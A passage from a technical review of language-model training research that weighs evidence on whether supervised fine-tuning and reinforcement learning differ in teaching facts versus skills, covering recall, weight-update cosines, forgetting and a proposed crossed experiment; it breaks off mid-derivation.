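On Natural Questions, RL raised accuracy by 12.7 points and SFT by 2.3. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4% with RL, and OLMo-2-7B from 22.8% to 36.9%. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6%, so the gain didn't fade with size. PPO worked about as well as GRPO. Training on one set of questions also improved accuracy on the others, except for SimpleQA, so the models hadn't just learned the conventions of a single dataset.

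The filter kept test questions that shared an answer with a training question but asked about something else. For example, a model could train on a question about who created Hermione Granger and be tested on who wrote the Harry Potter books. This overlap probably doesn't explain much of the gain, because SFT could have benefited from it too but barely improved on Natural Questions.

The grading is a bigger concern. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 answers before RL and 59 after, while the people accepted 56 and 64. The judge never accepted an answer that the people rejected, so wrongly accepted answers don't explain the gain. But it wrongly rejected 11 answers before RL and only 5 after, so the gain was 8 points by the human count instead of 14. The sample is too small to establish the true gain, but some of the measured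 improvement may come from answers becoming easier to grade.

On PopQA, however, which asks about many little-known people and things, SFT achieved 96% of RL's gain with Qwen, 76% with Llama and 73% with OLMo. These questions also covered facts that the models hadn't trained on, so SFT can improve access to stored facts too, although RL was better at it overall.

### Why Yang and colleagues call this unlocking

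The main reason to think that RL didn't teach new facts is that the training data didn't contain the tested facts. Rewarding the model for answering one question can't teach it the answer to an unrelated one, so the model must have already stored the answer, or at least enough information to make a good guess.

Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the model before RL to measure how often it already produced the right one. They then looked at the questions this model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token. RL fixed about 52% of these errors when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, and about 84% when it had appeared in 65 or more. RL still fixed 6–13% of the errors when the right answer had never appeared in the samples.

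They also counted how many questions each model answered correctly at least once in $k$ attempts (pass@$k$). After RL, the model did as well in one or two attempts as it had in 16 or 32 before. The difference shrank as the number of attempts grew, and with 256 attempts the original model could reach most of the answers that RL had made available in fewer. Yang and colleagues conclude that RL moved probability toward answers that the model could already produce.

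Success within 256 attempts is imperfect evidence that a model has stored the answer, though. If a model has stored only the century of an event and guesses the year at random, 256 guesses will include the right year 92% of the time. The repair rates are better evidence, because RL on other questions should not make a model that is only guessing favour the right year over the other 99.

Yang and colleagues then found that the hardest training questions were the most useful. They sorted questions by how often the original model had found the right answer in 128 samples, and trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from three groups. Training only on questions with no right answers, which made up about 18% of the training data, gave 83% of the gain from the full dataset. Questions with 3 to 64 right answers gave 70%, and those with 65 or more gave 31%. These percentages add up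 to 184%, so the models evidently learned much the same thing from each group.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, but a correct answer missing from 128 samples can still appear during training. If its probability is 0.5%, it has a 53% chance of being absent from 128 samples and an 18% chance of appearing at least once in the 40 samples that RL draws over eight passes. When it is the only correct answer in a group of five, its advantage is 2 and each wrong answer's is −0.5. The update makes the correct answer more probable, so it is more likely to appear on the next pass. Improvements learned on other questions can also raise its probability before the model has sampled it. The average reward on the hardest group of questions started near zero and climbed steadily, which fits this explanation.

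The failure on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions, seems more likely to be due to missing knowledge than to sparse rewards. Models of this size may not have stored most of the facts in SimpleQA, in which case RL couldn't help by improving access to them. Yang and colleagues also suggest this, but they attribute the failure mainly to sparse rewards, since the models began with about 4% accuracy. However, RL worked on the hardest group of training questions, where rewards were also sparse at first and there were no more questions than in SimpleQA's training set of 2,000. Training on the other datasets, where rewards were plentiful, didn't help with SimpleQA either.

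In the simplified memory, this pattern fits a change in how the model forms queries better than a change in the strength of particular facts. But real keys overlap, and if many facts share part of their keys, training on some of them while strengthening the shared part would also help with the rest. This improvement would involve a change to the weights of the store itself.

### How reasoning helps recall

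A model can also recall more without any change to its weights. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with and without written reasoning before the answer. Most of the questions needed only one fact, which left little to work out step by step, but reasoning helped at least as much on these as on the few more complex ones. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

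Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from having more tokens to compute with. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% with the model's real reasoning. A single copy helped less. Adding more copies stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens and then made the answers worse.

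The content of the reasoning matters too, especially when the model has many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning in the pass@$k$ tests. For example, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. With reasoning switched off, it also got it right when given a list of the first nine kings.

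The method is risky because the model may recall the supporting facts incorrectly. On SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Some of this gap arises because the model gets both facts and answers wrong more often on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

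The gains from reasoning often grew with the number of attempts, unlike the gains from RL in Yang and colleagues' tests. When Qwen3-32B had 100 attempts at each SimpleQA question, reasoning nearly doubled the number it could answer. RL without reasoning seems mainly to reorder the answers a model can give directly, while reasoning changes the text the model is answering from, which lets it give other answers. However, the models in *Thinking to Recall* had learned to reason during training, while Yang and colleagues asked ordinary instruction-tuned models to think step by step. That prompting helped less than RL, and not in every case.

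These results make it hard to separate a model's stored facts from its procedure for finding them. A model can search for one king of Nepal by listing the kings, but this only works because it has stored the others, so those facts are part of the retrieval procedure.

### RL that adds new facts

If RL only unlocks what a model has already stored, it should fail on documents the model has never seen. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, found that it does fail, and then changed the algorithm so that RL worked. Their method, GRIN, begins with SFT on simple questions and answers that the model extracts from each sentence of the documents. The model then writes more varied questions and answers with the whole document in view. Finally, RL trains the model to answer these new questions without the document.

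For each question, the model samples eight answers, and GRIN adds the prepared answer to the group as a ninth. The advantage is the reward minus the group average. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $n$ of the eight sampled answers are right, the prepared answer $a^\star$ contributes

$$A^\star\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid q),\qquad A^\star=\frac{8-n}{9}.$$

When every sampled answer is wrong, $A^\star$ is 0.89 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.11. When half are right, $A^\star$ is 0.44, and when all are right it is zero.

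This term is supervised training, because its gradient is the SFT gradient on the prepared answer multiplied by a weight that falls as the model learns. Earlier methods that mix outside answers into RL also multiply by the ratio of the model's probability for the answer to the source's probability for it. This ratio is tiny for a new fact. If the model gives "Princeton" a probability of 0.001 and the source gives it 0.9, the gradient toward "Princeton" shrinks by a factor of 900. Hou and colleagues removed the ratio, which makes the method work on new facts by making it more like SFT.

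The tests of GRIN used Qwen3-4B and 776 documents about subjects the model didn't know. Besides single-fact questions, there were combined questions, which asked for two to four facts at once, and inference questions, which required the model to work something out, such as a person's age at an appointment. The results are in per cent.

| Training | Single fact | Combined | Inference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
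| None | 11.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Self-Tuning, the best supervised baseline | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.3 |
| GRIN with SFT as the last stage | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| GRIN with ordinary GRPO as the last stage | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 35.1 |

GRIN scored 21 points higher than SFT on the same data, but that comparison is unfair to SFT. Hou and colleagues deliberately kept some poor questions because they expected RL to tolerate them, and they acknowledge that such questions could harm SFT. Self-Tuning, which uses its own supervised data, is a fairer comparison, and GRIN beat it by 11 points. Longer training does not fully explain GRIN's lead. On a second set of documents, the supervised baselines stopped improving after about 15 passes and were still well behind GRIN after 50.

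GRIN's advantage over Self-Tuning varied across the three kinds of question. GRIN was no better at recalling single facts, but it was almost twice as good at combining them and more than four times as good at drawing inferences. This would make sense if the supervised parts of GRIN stored the facts and the RL part taught the model to use them. Hou and colleagues conclude that RL lets a model absorb knowledge, while SFT only lets it memorize, but the single-fact scores are no evidence that GRIN stored more facts than Self-Tuning.

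The result for ordinary GRPO is harder to fit into this division. The model had already been through SFT on the facts, yet after GRPO it answered fewer single-fact questions correctly than the untrained model. Hou and colleagues explain that RL gets no useful signal when every answer is wrong, but a complete lack of signal would have left the model with whatever SFT had taught it. Their reward also gave points for correct formatting and for sharing words with the prepared answer, so wrong answers earned different amounts and RL could train on the differences. The learning rate was 20 times the one Yang and colleagues used. RL under these conditions seems to have seriously damaged recall, either by erasing the new facts or by making them unreachable.

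The second set of documents contained invented changes to things the model believed, such as a different release date for a video game. GRIN averaged 43.7% on these, compared with 24.6% for Self-Tuning. With Llama-3.2-3B, the lead was only 3 points. After GRIN, Qwen3-4B still gave its old belief in at least one of five samples for 24% of the single-fact questions. GRIN had often added the new fact alongside the old one without replacing it.

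Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, took another approach, which they call reinforcement learning from augmented generation (RLAG). The model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once with relevant passages in the prompt and once without. Each time, its answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. Training then favours the answer $y_w$ given with the passages over the answer $y_l$ given without them. Write $Z$ for the set of passages and $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a text. Leaving out some limits on the individual terms, the loss is

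$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_z\sum_{z\in Z}\ell(z)+\beta\,\big[\ell(y_w\mid q,Z)-\ell(y_l\mid q)\big]-\gamma\Big),$$

where $\beta_z$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a fixed margin.

The sum over passages, which Nie and colleagues call a knowledge reward, is the log-probability of the passages, the same quantity that continued pretraining maximizes. When the model chooses the same option with and without the passages, RLAG sets $\beta$ to zero, which leaves only document training with a varying weight. The term for $y_w$ can't do much to put the facts into the weights, because it is computed with the passages in the prompt. Nie and colleagues also say that the terms for the two answers guide the training and don't embed knowledge directly.

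On questions about recent news, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right option 30.2% of the time before training, 35.8% after continued pretraining and SFT, and 54.9% after RLAG. RLAG's 19-point advantage over the supervised pipeline is 31 of the 162 test questions, too many to attribute to chance. On medical exam questions, the advantage was only 1.5 points. RLAG also used about eight times as much computing time as the supervised pipeline on the news. Nie and colleagues tested versions of RLAG with several parts removed, but every version kept the document term, so we can't tell how well the rest of the method would work without it. The test was also multiple choice, where a model can recognize an answer that it couldn't have produced.

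Both methods show that supervised and reinforcement signals can work together in a single update, so a model trained this way has no separate "SFT update" and "RL update" to compare. Neither method shows that a reward alone can add a new fact to the weights.

### One fact, several sets of weights

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) found that language models often don't store a fact in a single place that they use for every kind of question. The idea of a skill that reads from a store of facts assumes this shared storage.

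They first tracked 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its training. They tested each fact in six formats, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from a list and judging a statement true or false. If all the formats used the same store of knowledge, a model that had learned a fact in one format should have been able to use it in any other format it could already handle. The model failed to do this in 47.9% of the cases that tested the prediction, and a 32-billion-weight model failed in 50.3%.

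Transfer between formats worked better in some directions than in others. Facts the model could already use to complete a sentence appeared on time in other formats in 62–94% of cases. For facts it could pick from a list, the rate was much lower unless the other format was true-or-false. Picking from a list probably takes less knowledge than producing the answer. SFT on documents teaches a model to continue text, so facts learned this way may carry over to other formats fairly well.

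Elhelo and colleagues then studied fully trained OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. For each combination of a fact and a format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needed only for that combination. When they switched off such a set in OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on the chosen combination fell by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. When they blanked out the subject's name in the prompt and restored the activity of only the chosen set, the model regained at least 69% of the lost accuracy.

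This could mean that the model keeps several copies of a fact, one for each format, or that it keeps one store with many separate routes out of it. The search penalized any set of parts that affected other formats, so it would have avoided a shared store even if one existed. The restored activity came from a run in which the model had seen the full question, so it could have carried information from a store in an earlier layer. Elhelo and colleagues caution that restoring the answer doesn't mean the chosen parts contain the whole fact.

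Even if there is only one store, these routes are a problem for a simple division between facts and skills. A general retrieval skill should serve many facts, so damaging it should impair recall of all of them, but these routes served one fact in one format. At least part of the mechanism that connects a question to its answer is therefore neither a general skill nor a fact available to every question.

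This machinery also helps explain why reasoning helps. On questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off the parts for one format cut Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20–72% when it answered directly, but only by 12–30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the parts for a different format cut direct accuracy by at most 8%, but accuracy with reasoning by 11–31%. Reasoning apparently lets a model reach a fact through routes it normally uses for other kinds of question.

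Yang and colleagues used RL to improve recall, but they trained and tested their models on open questions only. Their results therefore don't show whether RL improved a general retrieval skill or only strengthened routes specific to that format. A better general skill should also help the models judge statements about the same facts, while stronger format-specific routes might not.

### The reply that retrieval is a skill

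Supporters of separation can accept most of this evidence. Tang and colleagues describe their skill vector as containing a "how-to-recall" skill, and they never claimed that RL teaches only reasoning. If recall is a skill, RL should improve it. Yang and colleagues' results even help the case for separation, because a general retrieval skill would produce improvements that extend to untrained facts and other datasets. GRIN is also consistent with separation if the prepared answers supply the facts and the rest of RL teaches the model to use them.

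The reply works less well against Elhelo and colleagues, because the routes they describe are specific to single facts. It also makes the theory harder to test. If every improvement in answering counts as a skill, no score on closed-book questions can count against separation. The theory then has to be tested on the weights themselves, and there is little evidence of that kind. Among the researchers discussed in this section, only Tang and colleagues compared weight updates from SFT and RL. Yang, Hou, Nie, Calderon, Gekhman and their colleagues measured only behaviour. Elhelo and colleagues examined the insides of models by switching off parts after training, so their results don't show what SFT or RL had changed.

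The missing measurement would be fairly easy, because Yang et al. and Tang et al. both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A researcher could run SFT on a set of new facts and then RL on questions about half of them. If RL strengthens the stored facts themselves, its update should align more closely with the SFT update for the practised half than with a separate SFT update for the other half. If RL teaches a general way of retrieving stored facts, the two alignments should be about equal, and recall should improve for both halves.

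## Does the difference come from what is taught or from how?

In the experiments behind the orthogonality claim, SFT taught facts and RL taught skills, so the updates differed in both content and training method. A crossed design could separate the two by training four models from the same starting weights, one for each combination of content (facts or a skill) and method (SFT or RL). If content determines where the weights move, the two fact updates should resemble each other, and so should the two skill updates. If the method does, the resemblance should instead be between the two SFT updates and between the two RL updates.

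Four updates make six pairs. Researchers have compared the weights for only some of them.

| Updates compared | Content | Method | Published weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts by SFT, skill by RL | differs | differs | yes |
| Skill by SFT, skill by RL | same | differs | yes |
| Facts by SFT, skill by SFT | differs | same | in part |
| Facts by SFT, facts by RL | same | differs | in part |
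| Facts by RL, skill by RL | differs | same | none known |
| Skill by SFT, facts by RL | differs | differs | none known |

### What the existing comparisons show

Tang and colleagues present their cosine of −0.0018 as a comparison of facts with skills. But their SFT stage ended with questions like those used in RL, so the two stages taught much the same material by different methods. The cosine therefore fits the fourth row of the table almost as well as the first.

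Their cross-document pairs allow a small test of whether the particular facts affect the direction of the update. If they do, an SFT update and an RL update should be more alike when they concern the same documents. They were no more alike, and if anything the cosine was slightly more negative. The test isn't clean, because RL always came after SFT, but it provides no evidence that shared content makes the two methods' updates more alike.

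Zhu and colleagues come closer to holding content constant. Their SFT models learned from maths, code or a mixture of reasoning problems, and no model in their main comparison learned from new documents. Even when SFT and RL started from the same model and reached similar maths scores, SFT rotated the principal subspaces much more. SFT and RL updates can therefore differ even when both methods teach skills. However, this comparison covered rotation and singular values, not the angle between the two updates. The content was also only roughly the same, because SFT teaches a particular written solution, while RL rewards any solution with the right answer.

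Content affects the update when the training method stays fixed. In Altaf's experiments with SFT on instructions, Wikipedia text and code, the cosine similarity between updates was at least 13 times as high for repeated runs on the same kind of data as for runs on different kinds. The three kinds of data differed in format and vocabulary as well as in facts, so the experiments don't isolate the difference between learning facts and learning skills. They do rule out the idea that all SFT updates share one direction.

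### Four skills taught by both methods

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* has the most systematic comparison across tasks. It trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, separately on maths, science, code and logic puzzles, once with SFT and once with GRPO. All four are skills in the sense used here, so the experiment fills the skill half of the crossed design, with four tasks for each training method.

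The two methods had different side effects. SFT on maths raised maths accuracy from 82.0% to 84.4% but cut accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 15%. RL on maths raised maths accuracy to 85.6% and left logic at 33%. When the model learned the four skills one after another, it ended at 9% on logic with SFT and 43% with RL. Logic came last in the sequence, so forgetting can't explain the 9%. SFT on logic alone had reached 35%, so the earlier stages must have made logic harder to learn or damaged something more general, such as the model's ability to finish its answers.

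The weight updates from SFT and RL differed just as sharply. Cosines between updates for different tasks had magnitudes of up to about 1 for SFT and around $10^{-5}$ for RL. Some of the SFT cosines were negative, including the one between maths and code. The SFT updates were also about 250 times as long as the RL updates. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* concludes that RL naturally keeps tasks separate and that SFT makes them conflict.

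The SFT and RL runs weren't well matched, though. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $3\times10^{-6}$ for RL. The training data came mostly from different collections, and SFT used reasoning written by teacher models for every task. A shared teacher style could make the SFT updates similar whatever the subject, but it wouldn't explain the negative cosines.

The learning rate can account for only a small part of the difference in length. If training used Adam, the usual optimizer, each step has about the same size whether the gradient is large or small, so the gap in learning rates explains a factor of 3.3 out of about 250. The remaining factor of about 75 must come from the number of steps or from how consistently they point the same way. After $T$ steps in one direction, an update is $\sqrt{T}$ times as long as after $T$ steps in random directions, so even in this extreme case,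 consistent direction alone would need about 5,500 steps to produce a factor of 75. The SFT runs may simply have taken more steps.

A less obvious problem is the starting point of the adapters. The cosines come from models trained with LoRA, in which the update is proportional to $BA$. Usually $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero. If an update is very small, $A$ hardly moves from its random start $A_0$, and the update is close to a multiple of $BA_0$. Two runs with the same $A_0$ then have a cosine close to that of their $B$ matrices. If the runs start from different random values, the similarity nearly disappears. With rank 64 and vectors of 1,536 entries, two updates with identical $B$ matrices would typically have a cosine of only

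$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{64\times1536}}\approx 0.003,$$

assuming that $B$ spreads its strength evenly.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* reports the rank and scale of its adapters but not their random seeds. SFT and RL ran in different software, so the runs may have shared a seed under one method but not the other. One reason to suspect this is that Nikolich and colleagues' LoRA runs with different seeds had cosines of at most 0.36 even on the same data, which makes values near 1 between runs on different tasks surprisingly high. Training all the weights, or giving every adapter the same $A_0$, would settle the question.

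Zhu and colleagues found that separate RL runs on this model changed many of the same weights. If the cosines are right, RL updates for different tasks would be orthogonal even though they are not in separate parts of the network.

### Does subtracting the average reward make tasks orthogonal?

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* offers a derivation to explain its measurements. Write $s_k=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$ for the gradient that would make sampled answer $y_k$ more likely. GRPO adds these gradients up, weighted by the advantages:

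$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat A_k\,s_k.$$

Because each advantage is a reward measured against the group's average, the advantages add up to zero. Subtracting the group's average gradient $\bar s$ from every $s_k$ therefore leaves $g$ unchanged:

$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\hat A_k\,(s_k-\bar s).$$

In reinforcement learning, only the differences between answers to a prompt contribute to the update, because whatever the answers have in common, such as language, format or topic, cancels out. SFT gives every target text a weight of 1, so nothing cancels.

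The next step is to bound the interference between tasks $i$ and $j$, defined as the expected inner product of their gradients. For SFT, it can't exceed $M_iM_j$, where $M_i$ is the typical length of the gradient on a target text. For GRPO, it can't exceed $V_iV_j$, where $V_i$ is the typical length of $s_k-\bar s$, a measure of how much the answers to one prompt vary. The measured lengths were about 7.1 for the SFT gradients and about 0.01 for the differences within a group in RL, so the bounds are about 50 and 0.0001.

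These limits apply to inner products, which can be small even when two gradients point in the same direction. For example, two identical gradients of length 0.01 have a cosine of 1, but their inner product is 0.0001, which satisfies the RL limit. The derivation shows that two RL gradients are too short to disturb each other much in a single step, but it doesn't explain why they would be orthogonal.

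An appendix to *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* bounds the cosine between gradients for different tasks by assuming that every $s_k$, in every task, is the sum of one large shared vector $\mu$ and a much smaller remainder. SFT keeps $\mu$, so its gradients for different tasks must be similar. If the remainders are a tenth as long as $\mu$, their cosine is at least 0.65. RL cancels $\mu$, so the cosine between its gradients is at most about $\gamma G$, where $\gamma$ is the largest cosine between remainders from the two tasks. With a group size $G$ of 16, this bound is informative only if $\gamma$ is below 1/16, since a cosine can never exceed 1. The result that RL gradients are nearly orthogonal therefore depends on assuming that remainders from different tasks are nearly orthogonal.

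The assumption of a large shared vector is also hard to square with on-policy sampling. When a model samples from its own distribution, the average of $s_k$ over all possible answers is exactly zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

There is no large common direction to remove, except what arises by chance from the answers the model sampled. If the rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, subtracting the group's average reward multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/G$, or 15/16 for groups of 16, and doesn't change its direction. The subtraction mainly helps by reducing noise.

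The reported measurements don't fit this identity well. With 16 independent samples, $s_k-\bar s$ should be about 97% as long as $s_k$, but it was about a tenth as long. One possible reason is that the model sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours its more likely answers. If the software computed gradients for the unadjusted probabilities, the samples weren't strictly on-policy, and the $s_k$ could share a common direction that subtracting $\bar s$ would remove.

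The strongest evidence that the RL updates carry separate skills comes from leaving each one out of a model built by adding all four. Accuracy on the omitted update's task fell by an average of 7.1 points, while accuracy on the other tasks rose by 0.6 points. But RL evidently doesn't make every pair of tasks compatible. In the same work, RL on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes interfered with both maths and code. A model combining the games and maths updates scored 6.0 points lower on games and 4.0 lower on maths than the separate models.

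### Two very different cosines for RL

Tang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.026 between two RL updates, more than a thousand times the value in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. Their value is most likely higher because their two runs taught the same task and differed only in the documents. If each update consists of a part common to both runs and an unrelated part, and the common part is equally large in both, the cosine equals the common part's share of the update's squared length, here about 2.6%.

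That is a small share, but it should be compared with the cosine between two RL runs on the same data, which neither paper reports. Altaf's repeated SFT runs reached only 0.08 to 0.19. If repeated RL runs are similar, 0.026 would be a considerable part of the highest value one could expect. The other differences between the studies could also widen the gap. Tang and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight model just after SFT on the documents, while *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* used a smaller model and may have started its adapters from different random values.

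If RL updates for maths and code are as unrelated as random vectors, an RL update will probably be unrelated to almost any other update, including an SFT update that teaches facts. A cosine near zero between SFT and RL updates would then be the default, so it would not be evidence of a difference between facts and skills in particular. Showing that skills have their own region would require two RL updates for different skills to be more similar to each other than either is to an update for facts.

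### What on-policy data contributes

"Method" covers several things that usually change together. GRPO learns from the model's own fresh answers, while SFT usually learns from text by someone else. GRPO also pushes wrong answers down. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated these two ingredients in an experiment on forgetting, the loss of older abilities during new training. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer chemistry questions in four ways:

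| | Only right answers | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text from outside the model | SFT | SimPO |
| The model's own fresh answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |

SimPO is a relative of DPO that contrasts right answers with wrong ones. The REINFORCE variant, 1–0 REINFORCE, gives each right answer a weight of 1 and each wrong one 0, so it amounts to SFT on right answers the model has just produced. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much as SFT. The source of the text, not the use of wrong answers, therefore protected the older abilities. The weights in 1–0 REINFORCE don't add up to zero, so the cancellation in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* isn't necessary for low forgetting.

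Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far training moves the model's outputs. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the model gives one a probability of 50%, the other 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 40%. Keeping only the right samples splits the probability 83% to 17% between them. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. SFT on a dataset that always gives the less likely answer can also make the model always right, but the divergence is then $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that policy-gradient RL with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the always-right solution closest to the starting model.

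To check that the method itself wasn't responsible, the researchers trained a toy network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any odd digit counted as a right answer for an odd image, so many output distributions were equally accurate. SFT on labels from the accurate distribution closest to the original network, which the researchers could calculate, caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL. The same loss can therefore cause a lot of forgetting or very little, depending on the training data.

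In this toy network, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. Updates of the same length can cause very different amounts of forgetting, so weight comparisons in general can be misleading. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. One of its training tasks was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and this is the closest thing to the missing case, in which RL teaches facts. The table shows the gain on MMLU and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. The answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

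| Model and training | Gain on MMLU | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 8.6 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 8.4 | 0.2 |

SFT and GRPO produced similar gains on Qwen, but only SFT seriously harmed performance on other tasks. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate by model but not by method, so a smaller learning rate for RL doesn't seem to explain the difference. On this evidence, RL still causes little forgetting when the task depends on knowledge. But the prompt asked the models to reason before choosing an option, so RL may have improved their reasoning or their handling of multiple-choice questions more than their recall. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the weights.

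On MMLU, their REINFORCE runs, which left out GRPO's advantage estimate, agree with the result from Shenfeld and colleagues. The runs are less convincing on instruction following, where Llama lost 7.7 points on other tasks with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO, although it gained slightly less on the task itself with REINFORCE. On an arithmetic task, Llama gained only 7.5 points with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO, and a model that has learned little has had less opportunity to forget. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models on instruction following.

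Chen and colleagues also asked how recent the model's own answers have to be. SFT on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached the same accuracy with little or no forgetting. So the answers have to be updated as the model changes.

They are more sceptical about KL. Across their models and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, accounting for about 27% of the variation. For the smallest Llama model on MMLU, SFT on the 70-billion-weight model's answers produced a larger KL divergence than SFT on the small model's own answers (48.4 vs 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 vs 34.6 points). KL separates RL from SFT well in their data but ranks the two kinds of SFT poorly.

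### How much of RL's advantage is its data?

RL also tends to train on more text than the SFT runs researchers compare it with. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside maths. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse than RL, whether the solutions came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained model itself. Solutions from the RL-trained model worked better than those from Qwen3-14B.

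But RL had generated eight solutions for each problem. When the researchers gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, it nearly matched RL on the other benchmarks. When they added about 98,000 wrong solutions to match RL's total, it did about as well as RL. SFT on a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than RL. The wrong solutions may have helped because they can still contain many correct steps.

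Hou, Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether RL generalizes while SFT memorizes depends on the SFT data. But most of the successful data came from a model already trained with RL, so SFT was partly copying what RL had found. The experiment shows that SFT can pass this ability on without the GRPO loss, but it doesn't establish whether SFT could have found it without RL.

All three studies suggest that much of what people attribute to the RL algorithm comes from the text it trains on. None of them compared the directions of the updates, so we don't know whether SFT on fresh or RL-generated answers also moves the weights as RL does. The nearest evidence suggests it doesn't. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the group's average reward changed the shape of the update, but training on the model's own correct answers did not. So what protects older abilities may not be what gives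 RL updates their shape.

On-policy data also ties the training method to the content, and no choice of algorithm can fully separate them. A model can practise a skill on its own answers because some of them are already right, but new facts have to come from outside text, and learning them requires a large change in the model's outputs on at least some prompts. Chen and colleagues found a parallel in a simulation with simple bell curves, where the equivalent of RL also began to cause forgetting once the target was far from the starting distribution. Some of the difference between fact updates and skill updates may therefore come from how unlikely the target text was at the start, rather than from the type of content or the loss.

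### An experiment that could decide

Researchers have run parts of the crossed design, but a comparison of all four updates from one starting model is missing. That model would need some access to the facts, or RL couldn't teach them. Researchers could invent a few thousand people, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and train the model briefly on their biographies until it answers correctly about 5% of the time. With groups of 16 samples, 56% of the groups would then contain at least one right answer. The skill should need no new facts, such as solving arithmetic puzzles that state all their numbers, and should start at a similar success rate. All four runs would start from this model, not from the result of another run.

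Two further runs would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. Both would use SFT on correct answers that the model has just sampled, with one run for the facts and one for the skill. If the resulting updates resemble those from RL, the source of the text matters more than the algorithm.

The runs should train all the weights, store them in fp32 and use the same optimizer and learning rate. Researchers should save the weights often so they can compare the runs at the point where their updates have the same length. Updates of equal length may still leave the models with different accuracy, so researchers should also compare the runs at equal accuracy and report the KL divergence in both comparisons. They should repeat each run with several new seeds to show how high the cosine between two updates can get when only the seed differs.

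Let $F$ stand for an update that teaches facts and $S$ for one that teaches the skill, with the method as a subscript, and let $c$ be the cosine between two updates. The pairs that share neither content nor method give a baseline:

$$c_0=\tfrac12\big[c(F_{\text{SFT}},S_{\text{RL}})+c(S_{\text{SFT}},F_{\text{RL}})\big].$$

The effects of content and method are then

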